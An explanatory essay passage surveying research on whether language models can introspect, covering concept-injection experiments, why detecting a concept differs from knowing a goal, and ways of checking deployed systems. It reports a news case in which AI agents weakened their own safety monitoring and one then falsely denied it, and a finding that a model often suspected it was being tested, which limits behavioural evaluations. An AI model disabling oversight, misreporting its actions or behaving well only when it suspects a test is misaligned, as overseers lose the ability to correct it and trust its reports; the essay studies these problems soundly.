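Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel object that in Lindsey's trials, something was odd exactly when a thought had been injected, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would score as well as one that could detect the injection. They therefore added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unaltered but told it, in the user's message, that it was obsessed with some concept.

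Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B both passed the original test, but they also reported injected thoughts when the message was odd and nothing had been injected. Singh and colleagues then asked them to choose between an altered message, altered internal activity and neither. Llama did little better than guessing and favoured "altered activity", while Qwen mostly answered "neither". The researchers conclude that success in the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They don't claim that models can't introspect, and they couldn't repeat the test on Claude because only Anthropic can alter its internal activity.

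In earlier studies, models seemed to predict measurements of their own internal activity, but simple programs that saw only the input text predicted the measurements equally well. The models could therefore have been responding to the text, without access to anything private. Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a model as introspecting only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

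Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that open models can detect an injection without identifying what was injected. When the models guessed wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who notice a reaction in themselves and explain it with the most plausible cause.

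Other results are harder to explain as models merely reacting to something odd. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected one of nine concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which normally denied that anything had happened. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers also carried 1.05 bits of information about which concept had been injected, where 0 would mean guessing and 3.17 would mean always being right. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, without false alarms. But the training might have given those models a new skill rather than brought out one they already had.

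Derek Shiller reran many of these experiments on a wide range of models for *LLM Introspection*, a review published on 4 December 2026. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, regardless of what they can detect. He adds that outsiders can't test the most promising models, so he thinks it is up to the companies to show that their models are different.

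### Why noticing a concept is not knowing a goal

Even perfect scores on concept injection wouldn't show that a model knows its own goals. An injected concept is present at a particular moment and place in the computation, whereas a goal shows up in choices across many situations and may not be actively represented while the model answers a question about itself. If Blandfort and Pawar are right that no single computation contains a model's general tendencies, introspection during one answer wouldn't reveal them.

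The problem is worse if, as Singh and colleagues object, a model detects only what is unusual. Such a model would not detect a goal that has shaped its answers since training, because the goal's effects would be normal for it. Similarly, a person may notice a sudden craving for chocolate more easily than the lifelong wish for recognition behind most of her career.

To report its goals, a model would also have to recognise what its internal activity is for. Someone who notices that she is thinking about her manager still has to work out whether she wants to please him, avoid him or take his job. Concept injection tests whether a model can name the subject of a thought, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model can identify the thought's purpose. Lindsey warns that models that correctly detect an injected thought often add details nobody can verify, such as what the thought felt like.

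### Checking systems in use

Outside the laboratory, computer logs can sometimes provide the ground truth for checking a self-report. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The logs could disprove the denial, but they couldn't establish why the agent had weakened the monitoring. OpenAI said that the agents might simply have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, and that it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial doesn't show that the agent was lying either, since it may have lost track of what it had done or described what such an agent would normally do.

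An observer who distrusts what a model says can test how it behaves, but this works less well if the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in tests of whether it would act against its developers' wishes, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases.

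Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the developer can be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time in similar situations. If the model might be behaving well because it suspects a test, only the 40 runs without suspicion are informative, and they are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7%. Good behaviour in the tests therefore can't settle whether the model would behave differently if it felt unobserved, though the figure for suspicion doesn't show that it would. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge the same weakness in their own tests, where the larger models' perfect records might partly reflect an ability to recognise a test.

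Developers can also try to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

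These translations have an advantage over asking, because the internal activity of a model that has learned to deny a goal may still reveal it. They could also help with tests by showing whether a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. But a fluent translation may still be wrong, so someone has to check it. Researchers can check a translator on concepts they injected or goals they planted. For a goal that arose in ordinary training, they would have to see whether the translation predicts what the model does next, preferably in situations where the model has no reason to suspect a test.
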